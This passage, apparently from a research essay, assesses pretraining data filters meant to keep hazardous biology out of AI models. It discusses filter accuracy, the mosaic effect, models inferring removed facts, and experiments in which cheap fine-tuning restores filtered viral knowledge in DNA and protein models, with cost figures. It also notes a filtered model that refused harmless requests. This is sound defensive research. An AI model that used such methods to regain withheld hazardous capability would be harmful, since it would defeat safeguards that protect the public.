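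A filter that deletes individual tokens (words or word fragments) works on an even smaller scale. Rathi and Radford, whose experiments used medicine in place of hazardous knowledge, first had to label millions of tokens as medical or not. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separated an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. One AI system described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones, about 600 in all. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

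This method took too much computation to run on an entire corpus, so Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million training tokens and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate those labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. In one, the new model could read the tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder.

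To compare token filtering with deleting whole documents, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the share of filtered text from 3 to 50 percent. Token filtering kept its advantage in biology across that range, and its lead in suppressing medicine grew with model size. The largest token-filtered models were about one-tenth as likely as unfiltered ones to answer ordinary health questions correctly, while document filtering had a milder effect.

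Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on text with placeholders learned the distinction well.

Token filtering outperformed document filtering even though its labels were less accurate. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on web text, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. Each error in token filtering wrongly removes or keeps only one word, rather than a whole page.

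Bad labels still did harm. The best token classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11 percent of the time. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random to see what would happen with a worse one. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19 percent:

1 − (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1) ≈ 0.19

Even small increases in label inconsistency made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the labels were poor. The remedy mentioned earlier, a lower threshold and a larger model, impaired everything else the models learned.

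In another experiment, a strong classifier was trained on labels from a weak one, which is closer to learning from a fallible person because the errors follow a pattern. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. Token classifiers did nearly as well when trained on labels for entire sentences or documents, so a developer may not need experts to mark every word.

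None of these experiments quite reproduces a dispute between experts. Random flips scatter errors across the corpus, so the filter still removes most of the material on any one hazardous subject. But if a group of virologists wrongly considers a technique harmless, every explanation of it stays in the training data, even if the filter's overall error rate is low.

### Whether biologists would agree

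No published study appears to measure how often experts agree on which biological text a filter should remove. *BioTIER* sorts 542 prompts into three sets, covering catastrophic risks, worrying biomedical research, and related but ordinary biology, which is a finer scale than most filters use. A kappa measuring agreement among independent experts who sorted the same prompts would be valuable. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* addresses the question more closely, but it concerns judgments about research projects. Reviewers can ask a project's scientists about their plans and safeguards, which they can't do for a paragraph in a training corpus.

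The biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's bird flu paper, so two members chosen at random would have voted the same way only 53 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about how consistently people would label ordinary documents, because the paper was among the hardest to judge and the members had discussed it together.

EleutherAI did not measure its filters' accuracy on the training data because labelling so much text would have taken considerable work. Its strict and lenient filters mostly agreed about scientific papers, which resembled the examples the filters had learned from. They disagreed far more about pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Experts could start by independently labelling the same few hundred StackExchange pages. If the experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa near 0.5, disagreement with one expert's labels would be a poor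 measure of a filter's mistakes.

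## When harmless pieces add up to hazardous knowledge

Even experts who agreed about every page could miss knowledge that no single page contains. Pieces of information that are each harmless can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called the *mosaic effect*. Suppose an agency publishes its total budget, $900 million, and other public documents show that all but one of its programs cost a total of $860 million. Anyone who finds both figures can subtract to get the secret cost of the remaining program, $40 million. A reviewer who saw only one of the documents would have no reason to withhold it.

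Like a reviewer who reads one document at a time, a filter classifier scores each document alone, so it can miss hazardous knowledge spread across several harmless ones. How much this matters depends on how well a model can combine the pieces. Governments have argued in court since the 1970s that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined (the "mosaic effect"), usually without having to prove that anyone could combine them.

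### Classification by compilation

Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items, a practice known as *classification by compilation*. The Department of Justice explains that Executive Order 13526 allows this only if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if that association or relationship meets the usual standards for classification.

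Training slides in the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification and Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act* give the example of an intern at a security agency who gathers unclassified data on terrorism into a report. His superiors notice trends that are visible only when the data are together, and conclude that publishing the report would harm national security. They may classify the report, even though every item in it is unclassified.

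The department distinguishes this from the *mosaic theory*, which concerns what an outsider could learn by combining a government record with public information. In the slides, an official is about to release a log of tracking numbers, dates and abbreviated place names. The log is harmless even as a whole, but a reader might work out classified information by combining it with what is already public. Courts have let agencies withhold such records. In 2017 one court accepted the State Department's argument that an expert could tell which country was missing from a gap in an alphabetical list of countries.

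An official can classify the intern's report and leave the items in it public, but an AI developer can't do the equivalent because the pieces are combined inside the model. Unless the developer withholds the model, it can prevent the combination only by deleting some of the harmless pieces from the training data.

### The mosaic theory in court

In an early case, *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the alleged interception of their messages by the National Security Agency, which monitors foreign communications. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the government refuse to say whether it had intercepted the messages. The judges reasoned that gathering intelligence had become like building a mosaic, in which an analyst fits together thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces.

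Two years later, the same court considered a Freedom of Information Act request for the amounts the CIA had paid in legal fees. The Act lets anyone ask for government records. The law professor Stephen Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that the court saw no apparent way for disclosure of the fees to endanger national security. It still let the CIA withhold them, because they might help someone with other small leads identify a covert transaction.

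In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted a more specific inference. The CIA wanted to withhold the names of researchers in MKULTRA, its secret program of research on controlling human behavior, and the names of the universities and other institutions where they worked. The Court agreed that someone who knew about the research could work out who had done it from the name of the institution. An outsider can judge whether that reasoning is plausible, which is much harder to do with the legal fees.

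In 1982 William Webster, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), published an article describing "Operation Mosaic", the bureau's attempt to test the mosaic effect. He explained how people could learn about the bureau's informants or investigations by combining records released at different times with what they already knew. Decades later, the researcher Ryan Shapiro sued for the records of the test. In 2019, according to FindLaw's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, an appeals court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained why some files fell outside his request, or how it knew that others no longer existed. An agency's account of its own test is weak evidence when outsiders cannot examine the records.

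### An argument that nobody can refute

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he called the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it too broadly and in ways that nobody could disprove. Agencies had begun to use it more aggressively after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

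In *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview that year, Pozen said the argument could be extended to "pretty much anything", since any fact might become dangerous in combination with others. He also said it was "pretty much impossible to rebut". Someone requesting the record would have to show that no unknown adversary could use it in any unknown way.

Pozen's main example was a lawsuit over deportation hearings, which had traditionally been open to the public. After the September 11 attacks, the government closed a whole group of them, on the theory that terrorists might piece together what they heard. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the closure without asking what any particular hearing might reveal, although another appeals court rejected the same policy that year.

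Schulhofer describes a 2004 ruling that went further. An appeals court let the CIA withhold all the public-source material in certain files, because an official picking out the harmless items might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. On that reasoning, an agency can keep a record secret to guard against a danger that its own experts cannot see, which leaves a judge nothing to review.

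The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer observed in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Agencies have a good reply to some of this criticism, which is that they know more than judges about what adversaries have already collected. Pozen accepted that courts should respect a plausible claim, but he wanted judges to examine it first.

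One judge had recently rejected this kind of argument, in a case where a reporter wanted summary statistics on a type of search warrant that lets the FBI delay telling the person it searched. The FBI argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt, but the judge found this too weak and ordered the release. Pozen said it was the only freedom-of-information case in which a court had rejected the mosaic argument. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 1* recounts that a year earlier, another court acknowledged that the argument might "cast too wide a net" but still let the FBI use it to withhold statistics.

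An AI developer could misuse the argument in the same way. Almost any page of chemistry might help a model infer something dangerous, so a cautious enough developer could justify deleting all of them. Unlike a court, though, a developer can test the claim. Anyone who wants to delete an ordinary textbook for this reason should have to name the fact a model might infer from it. The developer can then train small models with and without the textbook, and ask them for that fact or for a harmless one that stands in for it.

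### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence that people can rebuild a secret from public sources comes from an experiment at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. By 1964 a handful of countries had the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for another, the "nth country", to design one. It gave the task to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

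Their goal was to design an explosive powerful enough to matter militarily, and they could use only unclassified literature. They did not build or test anything. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's specialists worked out what would have happened and told them.

The physicists finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. The government later released the laboratory's summary report with heavy redactions. The unredacted text indicates that weapons experts considered the design credible.

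Under the rule for the Smyth Report, even 15 person-years of effort was too little to make secrecy worthwhile, and three is a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because the rule applied to individual facts, and the government had published much more about nuclear physics by 1964. Still, the experiment is far better evidence than the claims in the court cases, because the team had a fixed target and limited sources, and the people who judged the result already knew the right answer.

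It was a single team, however, and its members had doctorates in physics. They also had help that no library could provide from specialists at Livermore, who presumably sent back reliable answers at once. A real country would have had to carry out its own experiments, and some would have failed or given misleading results. Building a weapon also takes much more than a design on paper.

The experiment showed that the public literature of the 1960s contained enough pieces for capable people willing to spend years assembling them. The laboratory didn't test whether removing a few publications would have stopped or slowed the team, and the experiment provided no evidence about machines.

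### The city that no document names

A language model reads far more than any physicist, but that doesn't mean it can combine what it reads. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that is missing from their training data by using hints spread across that data, without seeing those hints in the prompt. This is called *out-of-context reasoning*.

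In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of short exchanges about places with names such as "City 50337". Each exchange gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a real city, such as the distance of about 16,900 kilometers between City 50337 and Sydney. One distance narrows a place's location to a circle on the globe, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually settles which point is right. City 50337 was Paris, but no training document identified it as Paris.

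The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities and ten fine-tuned models. It could also use what it had inferred. Given a choice between a typical food of the city's country and foods from neighboring countries, it assigned the right food an average probability of 57 percent.

The other four tasks called for different kinds of inference:

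| Task | What the training documents contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Results of individual flips | How strongly each coin favored heads | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed which of two coins they had learned about |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of arithmetic rules with meaningless names | The rule behind each name | Often right for simple rules such as "add 14", much worse for more complicated ones |
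| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two rules, with no names at all | Which two rules had produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80 percent average probability on the right value |

The coin task gives the clearest example of a fact that no small group of documents reveals. Some coins came up heads 70 percent of the time and others 80 percent. To tell the two kinds apart with 90 percent confidence, a model had to combine at least 122 flips.

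The larger model, GPT-4, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them it had learned the training documents no better than GPT-3.5, so it seems to have improved because it was better at drawing conclusions. The researchers were cautious about attributing the improvement to size, because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

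They also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed the cities, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the answers during training, rather than recalling the documents and working out the answers when asked.

These conditions favored inference. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, with no irrelevant pages in between. Hints about a removed biology fact would be fewer and mixed in with hundreds of millions of other documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They added that the greater variety of real training data might make inference harder or easier.

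### Inference in training and reasoning in use

A model can also work out a missing fact after training by reasoning step by step. It writes out relevant facts it has learned, draws a conclusion, and uses it in the next step. Treutlein and colleagues did not let the models do this, so their results may understate what even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have worked out.

In an experiment reported in 2025, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught GPT-4o and other models pairs of invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could usually work out where the person's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer at once. They could sometimes answer at once when one of the facts was real and familiar from pretraining. This exception matters for filtering because most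 facts in ordinary science are familiar in this way.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related ability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They trained both models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. "Pangolin" always replied in German, "Albatross" gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" used words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies.

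The researchers then showed the models a conversation in the style of one chatbot and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could often identify Pangolin, but neither model was good at identifying the other two. Conversations full of words beginning with vowels even made GPT-4o less likely to answer "Axolotl". The models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned to use words beginning with vowels more readily if it had first been trained on the description of Axolotl.

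Imran and colleagues stated the relevant facts outright in the training data, and in the first experiment they put the clues in the prompt. Their results therefore show how well a model can apply what it has read, but are only indirect evidence of whether it could reconstruct a fact removed from that data.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so inference at the time of use is probably the greater risk for a filter. A developer who tests a filtered model only with quick multiple-choice questions could miss this risk. In a better test, the developer would give the model time to reason and ask it to derive the missing fact from the information left in its training data.

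### A dilemma for filtering

These findings suggest an argument against relying on filters:

1. A model can infer a removed fact from the text that remains.
2. To guarantee that it cannot, a developer would also have to remove the text that supports the inference.
3. That text is mostly ordinary science.
4. A developer must therefore either do without a guarantee or remove a great deal of ordinary science.

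There is good evidence for the first premise in simple puzzles, but hardly any in biology or chemistry. Anthropic reported that narrow filtering did little, which fits the premise but could also mean that the filter missed some hazardous pages. Even in the puzzles, inference was unreliable. GPT-3.5 needed thousands of examples and still failed to name the city 44 percent of the time.

Unreliable inference protects best when an attacker needs several facts. If a procedure has five missing steps, and a model infers each one correctly with a probability of 0.56, the chance that it gets all five right is

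0.56⁵ ≈ 0.06

A novice could not easily tell which steps were wrong. But this protection weakens quickly as models improve. At a probability of 0.95 for each step, the chance of getting all five right is 77 percent. A developer should therefore not count on today's error rates to prevent misuse of an open-weight model that people may still be building on years from now.

The second premise is true, but few people who keep secrets expect a guarantee. Under the rule for the Smyth Report, for example, secrecy only had to make an adversary do enough work. The Nth Country Experiment does not show that nuclear secrecy was useless, because most people who might want a bomb cannot hire two physicists for several years. A filter that forces a would-be attacker to find an expert or spend many more months may be worth having, even though a determined group could get around it.

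However, delay may be less useful against a model than against a team of physicists. The next country to attempt a design would have to repeat the physicists' work unless somebody leaked it. But if one user of an open-weight model finds a series of questions that leads it to the missing fact, other users can copy the questions in minutes.

Under the third premise, all the remaining text counts alike, but some pieces contribute much more than others. Treutlein and colleagues accounted for this in the city task by leaving out every known city within 2,000 kilometers of a hidden one, since a short distance to a familiar place would nearly have revealed the answer. In effect, they filtered out the most revealing documents. GPT-3.5 still named the right city more than half the time, because thousands of less revealing documents pointed to the same place.

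So removing the most useful pieces works only if the others can't take their place. Suppose that a model could infer a dangerous fact only by combining three others, and that a filter deletes each document about those three with a probability of 90 percent. The inference fails if every document about any one of the three is gone. Assume, pessimistically, that a single surviving document is enough for the model to learn a fact, and that the filter's misses are independent. If n documents mention each fact, the chance of blocking the inference is

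1 − (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³

| Documents that mention each fact | Chance that the filter blocks the inference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 1.5% |

A developer should therefore look for the rarest fact an inference depends on. If only a few specialized papers report that fact, deleting them could block the inference without removing much of the model's general knowledge. If every necessary fact is in standard textbooks, the filter will almost certainly fail unless it removes the whole subject, and the dilemma holds in full. Nobody seems to have measured how many hazardous inferences are of each kind. For those that depend on rare facts, the argument shows only that a filter is not certain to work.

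### Too many combinations to review

A developer might hope to find dangerous combinations by examining them directly, as the intern's superiors did with his report. But they had one collection in front of them, and even a small corpus contains an enormous number. The number of ways to choose three documents from 1,000 is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000

A reviewer who spent one minute on each group of three, and worked 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 1,400 years. Software would be faster but would have far more to check. A corpus of 400 million documents contains about 80 quadrillion pairs, and a program that checked a million every second would need about 2,500 years for the pairs alone. Checking groups of three would take even longer and still would not be enough, since the coin task required at least 122 documents.

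Working backward from the hazardous facts is more practical. Experts could list the facts they most want to keep out of a model, along with the rare findings that would let someone derive each one. A filter could look for those findings one document at a time. After training, the developer could give the model time to reason and ask it for each fact on the list, which tests all the combinations in the corpus at once.

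Experts who work backward may overlook a clue, which is the weakness the CIA pointed to in the 2004 case. They can list only the dangers they already know about, and a capable model might find a route to one of them that they had not considered. Testing the finished model could reveal such a route even if nobody can say which documents made it possible, but it would not reveal a danger missing from the list.

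## How long withheld knowledge stays withheld

A model that cannot work out a missing fact may still acquire it later, because anyone with the weights can train the model further or give it a document that contains the fact. State secrets are temporary too. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, considered how long the United States could expect to keep technical information from other countries. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The task force thought classified information was unlikely to stay secret for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would know it within about one.

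The task force reached these figures by judgment and had no way to measure them, but it could draw on past cases. Neither American nor Soviet secrecy had delayed Britain or China for long in building hydrogen bombs, and China tested its first in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic explosion. If secrecy delays others by only a few years, officials have to ask whether that delay justifies the drawbacks of secrecy. The task force thought the government would benefit from cutting the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent.

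Some secrets are kept much longer, at least from some people. Britain's breaking of German military codes in the Second World War remained largely unknown to the public until 1974, although thousands of people had worked on it. But one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war, so Soviet intelligence knew about the codebreaking about thirty years before the public did.

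### Spies and independent discovery

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Espionage explains part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

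But the spies could not supply uranium, reactors or trained physicists. Soviet scientists also had to check what they received, because it might contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. In 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and more powerful than the copy. The historian David Holloway estimated that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. If he is right, espionage saved them two or three years, and perfect secrecy would have delayed them by no more than that.

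An open-weight model can likewise regain withheld knowledge if someone fine-tunes it on the missing material or connects it to a search tool. A rival developer may also release an equally capable model without a filter, which has the same effect as independent discovery. The filter's protection lasts only until the first of these happens, so making a model harder to fine-tune achieves little if a rival releases an unfiltered one the next month.

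### What a missing paper told Georgy Flyorov

Withholding information can itself reveal something. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and published a short report in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on fission.

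Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret and that the Americans were probably trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too. The government restarted nuclear research later that year, but Soviet intelligence had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, so it is unclear how much difference the letter made.

The American physicists had good reason to stop publishing, since their silence about graphite helped keep German scientists on the wrong path. But Flyorov inferred from the same silence that a subject that had looked academic was now thought to have military uses, though he learned nothing from it about how to build a weapon.

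A filtered model could provide a similar clue. Someone could compare it with an unfiltered model and look for subjects on which it does unexpectedly badly. A gap covering a whole field, such as virology, reveals almost nothing, because everyone knows that virology includes some dangerous knowledge. But if the developer removed a single technique and left everything around it, the gap points to that technique. Narrow filters preserve more useful science, but they carry this risk of disclosure. The risk is probably small for well-known hazards, which published benchmarks already list by subject, and larger for a hazard that few people have recognized.

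### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The best-known test of how long a filter lasts is *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialized material. The strict filter used only a word search and removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the first part and 9.36 percent from the second. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the second part, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 percent.

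EleutherAI trained its unfiltered model until it correctly answered half the questions on the standard test of biological proxy knowledge, then compared it with the filtered models on two harder versions of the test. The first version kept 868 questions that three other language models had failed to answer correctly when shown only the answer options. The second had 1,076 questions and hid the options from the model, and the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, but the filter was more effective on the second, where they scored no better than chance.

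EleutherAI tested whether the knowledge would come back by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 specialist papers that had supplied the terms for its word list. Two passes through the papers totaled 305 million tokens and took about 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

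The filter's effect also lasted through fine-tuning on harmless text. Companies often train an open model further on their own documents, which can accidentally undo safeguards that developers added late in training. When EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on Wikipedia text for the same number of steps, their scores on the hazardous questions did not rise.

EleutherAI also tried teaching the models false biology instead of only leaving the real material out. It had a language model rewrite the specialist papers to include errors, and mixed the altered papers into the last part of training. This made the models only slightly slower to learn the real material, and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspected that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

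The ten thousand steps covered 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 percent of the model's pretraining data. EleutherAI acknowledged that this was not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, at little extra cost. The experiment ended before the filtered models caught up, so it gives a lower limit on the filter's resistance to this kind of attack.

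### Putting viruses back into Evo 2

Two research groups tested the filter on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the viruses of animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. Both groups fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on viral genomes from public databases. They measured the result mainly by *perplexity*, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next item in a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model guessing at random would have a perplexity of about 4, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

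Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how closely related the new data had to be to the missing viruses. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viruses of one genus, a group of related species, but held one species back. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI work, and would cost about $3 in rental fees. Generalizing to a whole missing genus was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 20 percent. In another, 2,000 steps had no significant effect.

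Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viruses, because a model that predicts sequences well may still predict the effects of mutations badly. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they put every mutation in the right order. Fine-tuning for about 29 H100-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

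They could reach almost the same score, 0.159, without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the unmodified model's internal activity and a few thousand laboratory measurements. The model evidently contained some useful information, which had either survived the filter or come from the organisms left in the training data. But part of the score came from the measurements themselves, because the same procedure scored about 0.10 with an ordinary text model never trained on DNA sequences. All these correlations are weak, and Wei and colleagues did not think the model posed a real-world threat.

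Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The table gives the median perplexity.

| Version of Evo 2 | On the 110 viruses | On the 12 unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
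| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of people | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original Evo 2 did barely better than guessing among four letters. Fine-tuning greatly improved its predictions for the viruses it was trained on, but on unseen viruses its advantage over the control was small enough to be due to chance. Black and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, though none had been trained on that virus's genome. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and a specialized program scored 0.8. For those predictions, using the specialized program would have worked better than fine-tuning Evo 2.

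Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could show that fine-tuning improved the model, but not how much of the lost ability it restored.

### Recovery for eighty dollars

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., October 2026) filled that gap. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters.

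The filter worked well before anyone tampered with it. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins better as they grew, but filtered models gained only 36 percent as much from the increase in size. On other proteins, they gained 99 percent as much. A narrow filter was also efficient. In models with 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives meant deleting 42 times as many entries as removing only proteins from viruses that infect people, but had only 1.6 times the effect.

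Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the deleted proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size at predicting viral proteins. The table shows the most computation this took for each model size, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The costs are based on an H100 GPU that rents for $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed.

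| Parameters | Computation for full recovery (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The largest models recovered their ability to predict the effects of mutations with even less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs. Two of the three groups that found ways around such filters withheld parts of their own work. Black and colleagues left some details out of their methods, and Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models or fine-tuning code.

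Maiwald and colleagues suggested that the cost of recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models, because it rises faster than model size. If the trend from 150 million to 3 billion parameters continued, recovery would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000 for a model a hundred times larger than their largest. That might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group, and the extrapolation is shaky because the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

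### Training against the removed text

A developer who has collected hazardous text to delete it could also use it to make the model worse at the subject. Glarou and Jaggi tried this in *DETER* (November 2026), using medicine in place of hazardous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the tokens in their corpus, and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on the most strongly medical of the deleted documents, adjusting the weights in the opposite direction so that the model became worse at predicting those documents.

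They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens the models needed to predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering alone | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
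| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required about twenty times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, and the gap had widened with each increase in size. DETER had almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text, but did somewhat more damage to its knowledge of biology. Labelling errors also do more harm under DETER, because it may train the model to get the content of a wrongly flagged useful document wrong, whereas an ordinary filter only keeps the model from reading it.

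In absolute terms, the added protection is slight. If a medical paper contains about 7,000 tokens, an attacker would need to fine-tune on roughly 14 papers to undo the document filter and 300 to undo DETER. Glarou and Jaggi reported that every method they tested eventually failed by this measure. Still, an attacker would have to choose the papers deliberately, and medicine is a subject in which good papers are free and plentiful.

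### Why the results differ so much

These experiments seem to conflict at first. EleutherAI's model had not caught up after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but a smaller text model caught up after a three-thousandth as many. The protein model's token count below is an estimate based on the computation it used.

| Filtered model | Removed subject | Test of recovery | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
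| EleutherAI, 6.9 billion parameters | Biological proxy knowledge | Answering questions | More than 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting hidden letters | About 0.8 to 1.4 billion |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, document filter | Medicine | Predicting medical text | 0.10 million |

The tests account for much of the difference between the two text models. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and format, before it learns many medical facts. EleutherAI's questions required particular facts, and a model that has never read a fact cannot supply it by imitating a journal's style. Glarou and Jaggi found some evidence of this. Even after DETER's models had caught up at predicting medical papers, they remained worse at medical questions than models that had only been filtered.

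Comparing text with proteins is harder because the protein model needed several times as many tokens to recover as EleutherAI used in its whole attack. If EleutherAI had continued for a billion tokens, its filtered model might have recovered too. The two results therefore may not conflict, though people often cite EleutherAI's as evidence that a filter is durable and the protein result as evidence that it is not. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs cost about $50 and infer that undoing its filter would cost less than $100. The $50 figure is sound, but the $100 figure is closer to a guess because EleutherAI's model had not fully recovered by the end of the run.

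The models may still differ in what they have to learn. All proteins consist of the same amino acids and obey the same physics, so much of what a model learns from bacteria or people also applies to viruses, and fine-tuning has to add only what is specific to viruses. A written procedure, by contrast, can depend on an arbitrary detail that a model has to read somewhere. EleutherAI similarly suggested that filters work better on scientific knowledge than on rudeness because precise facts come from few documents. But the evidence from proteins is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that knowledge transferred easily between related species but poorly between distant ones, and Maiwald and colleagues found that a model's skill with a viral family depended mainly on data from that family.

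### Whether data or computing is scarce

Text and proteins differ most clearly in how easily an attacker can obtain the missing data. Scientists deposit viral sequences in public databases, labeled with the virus's name. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing sequences out of their $80 figure, which was reasonable for proteins because anyone who could afford to rent a processor for a day could also get the data.

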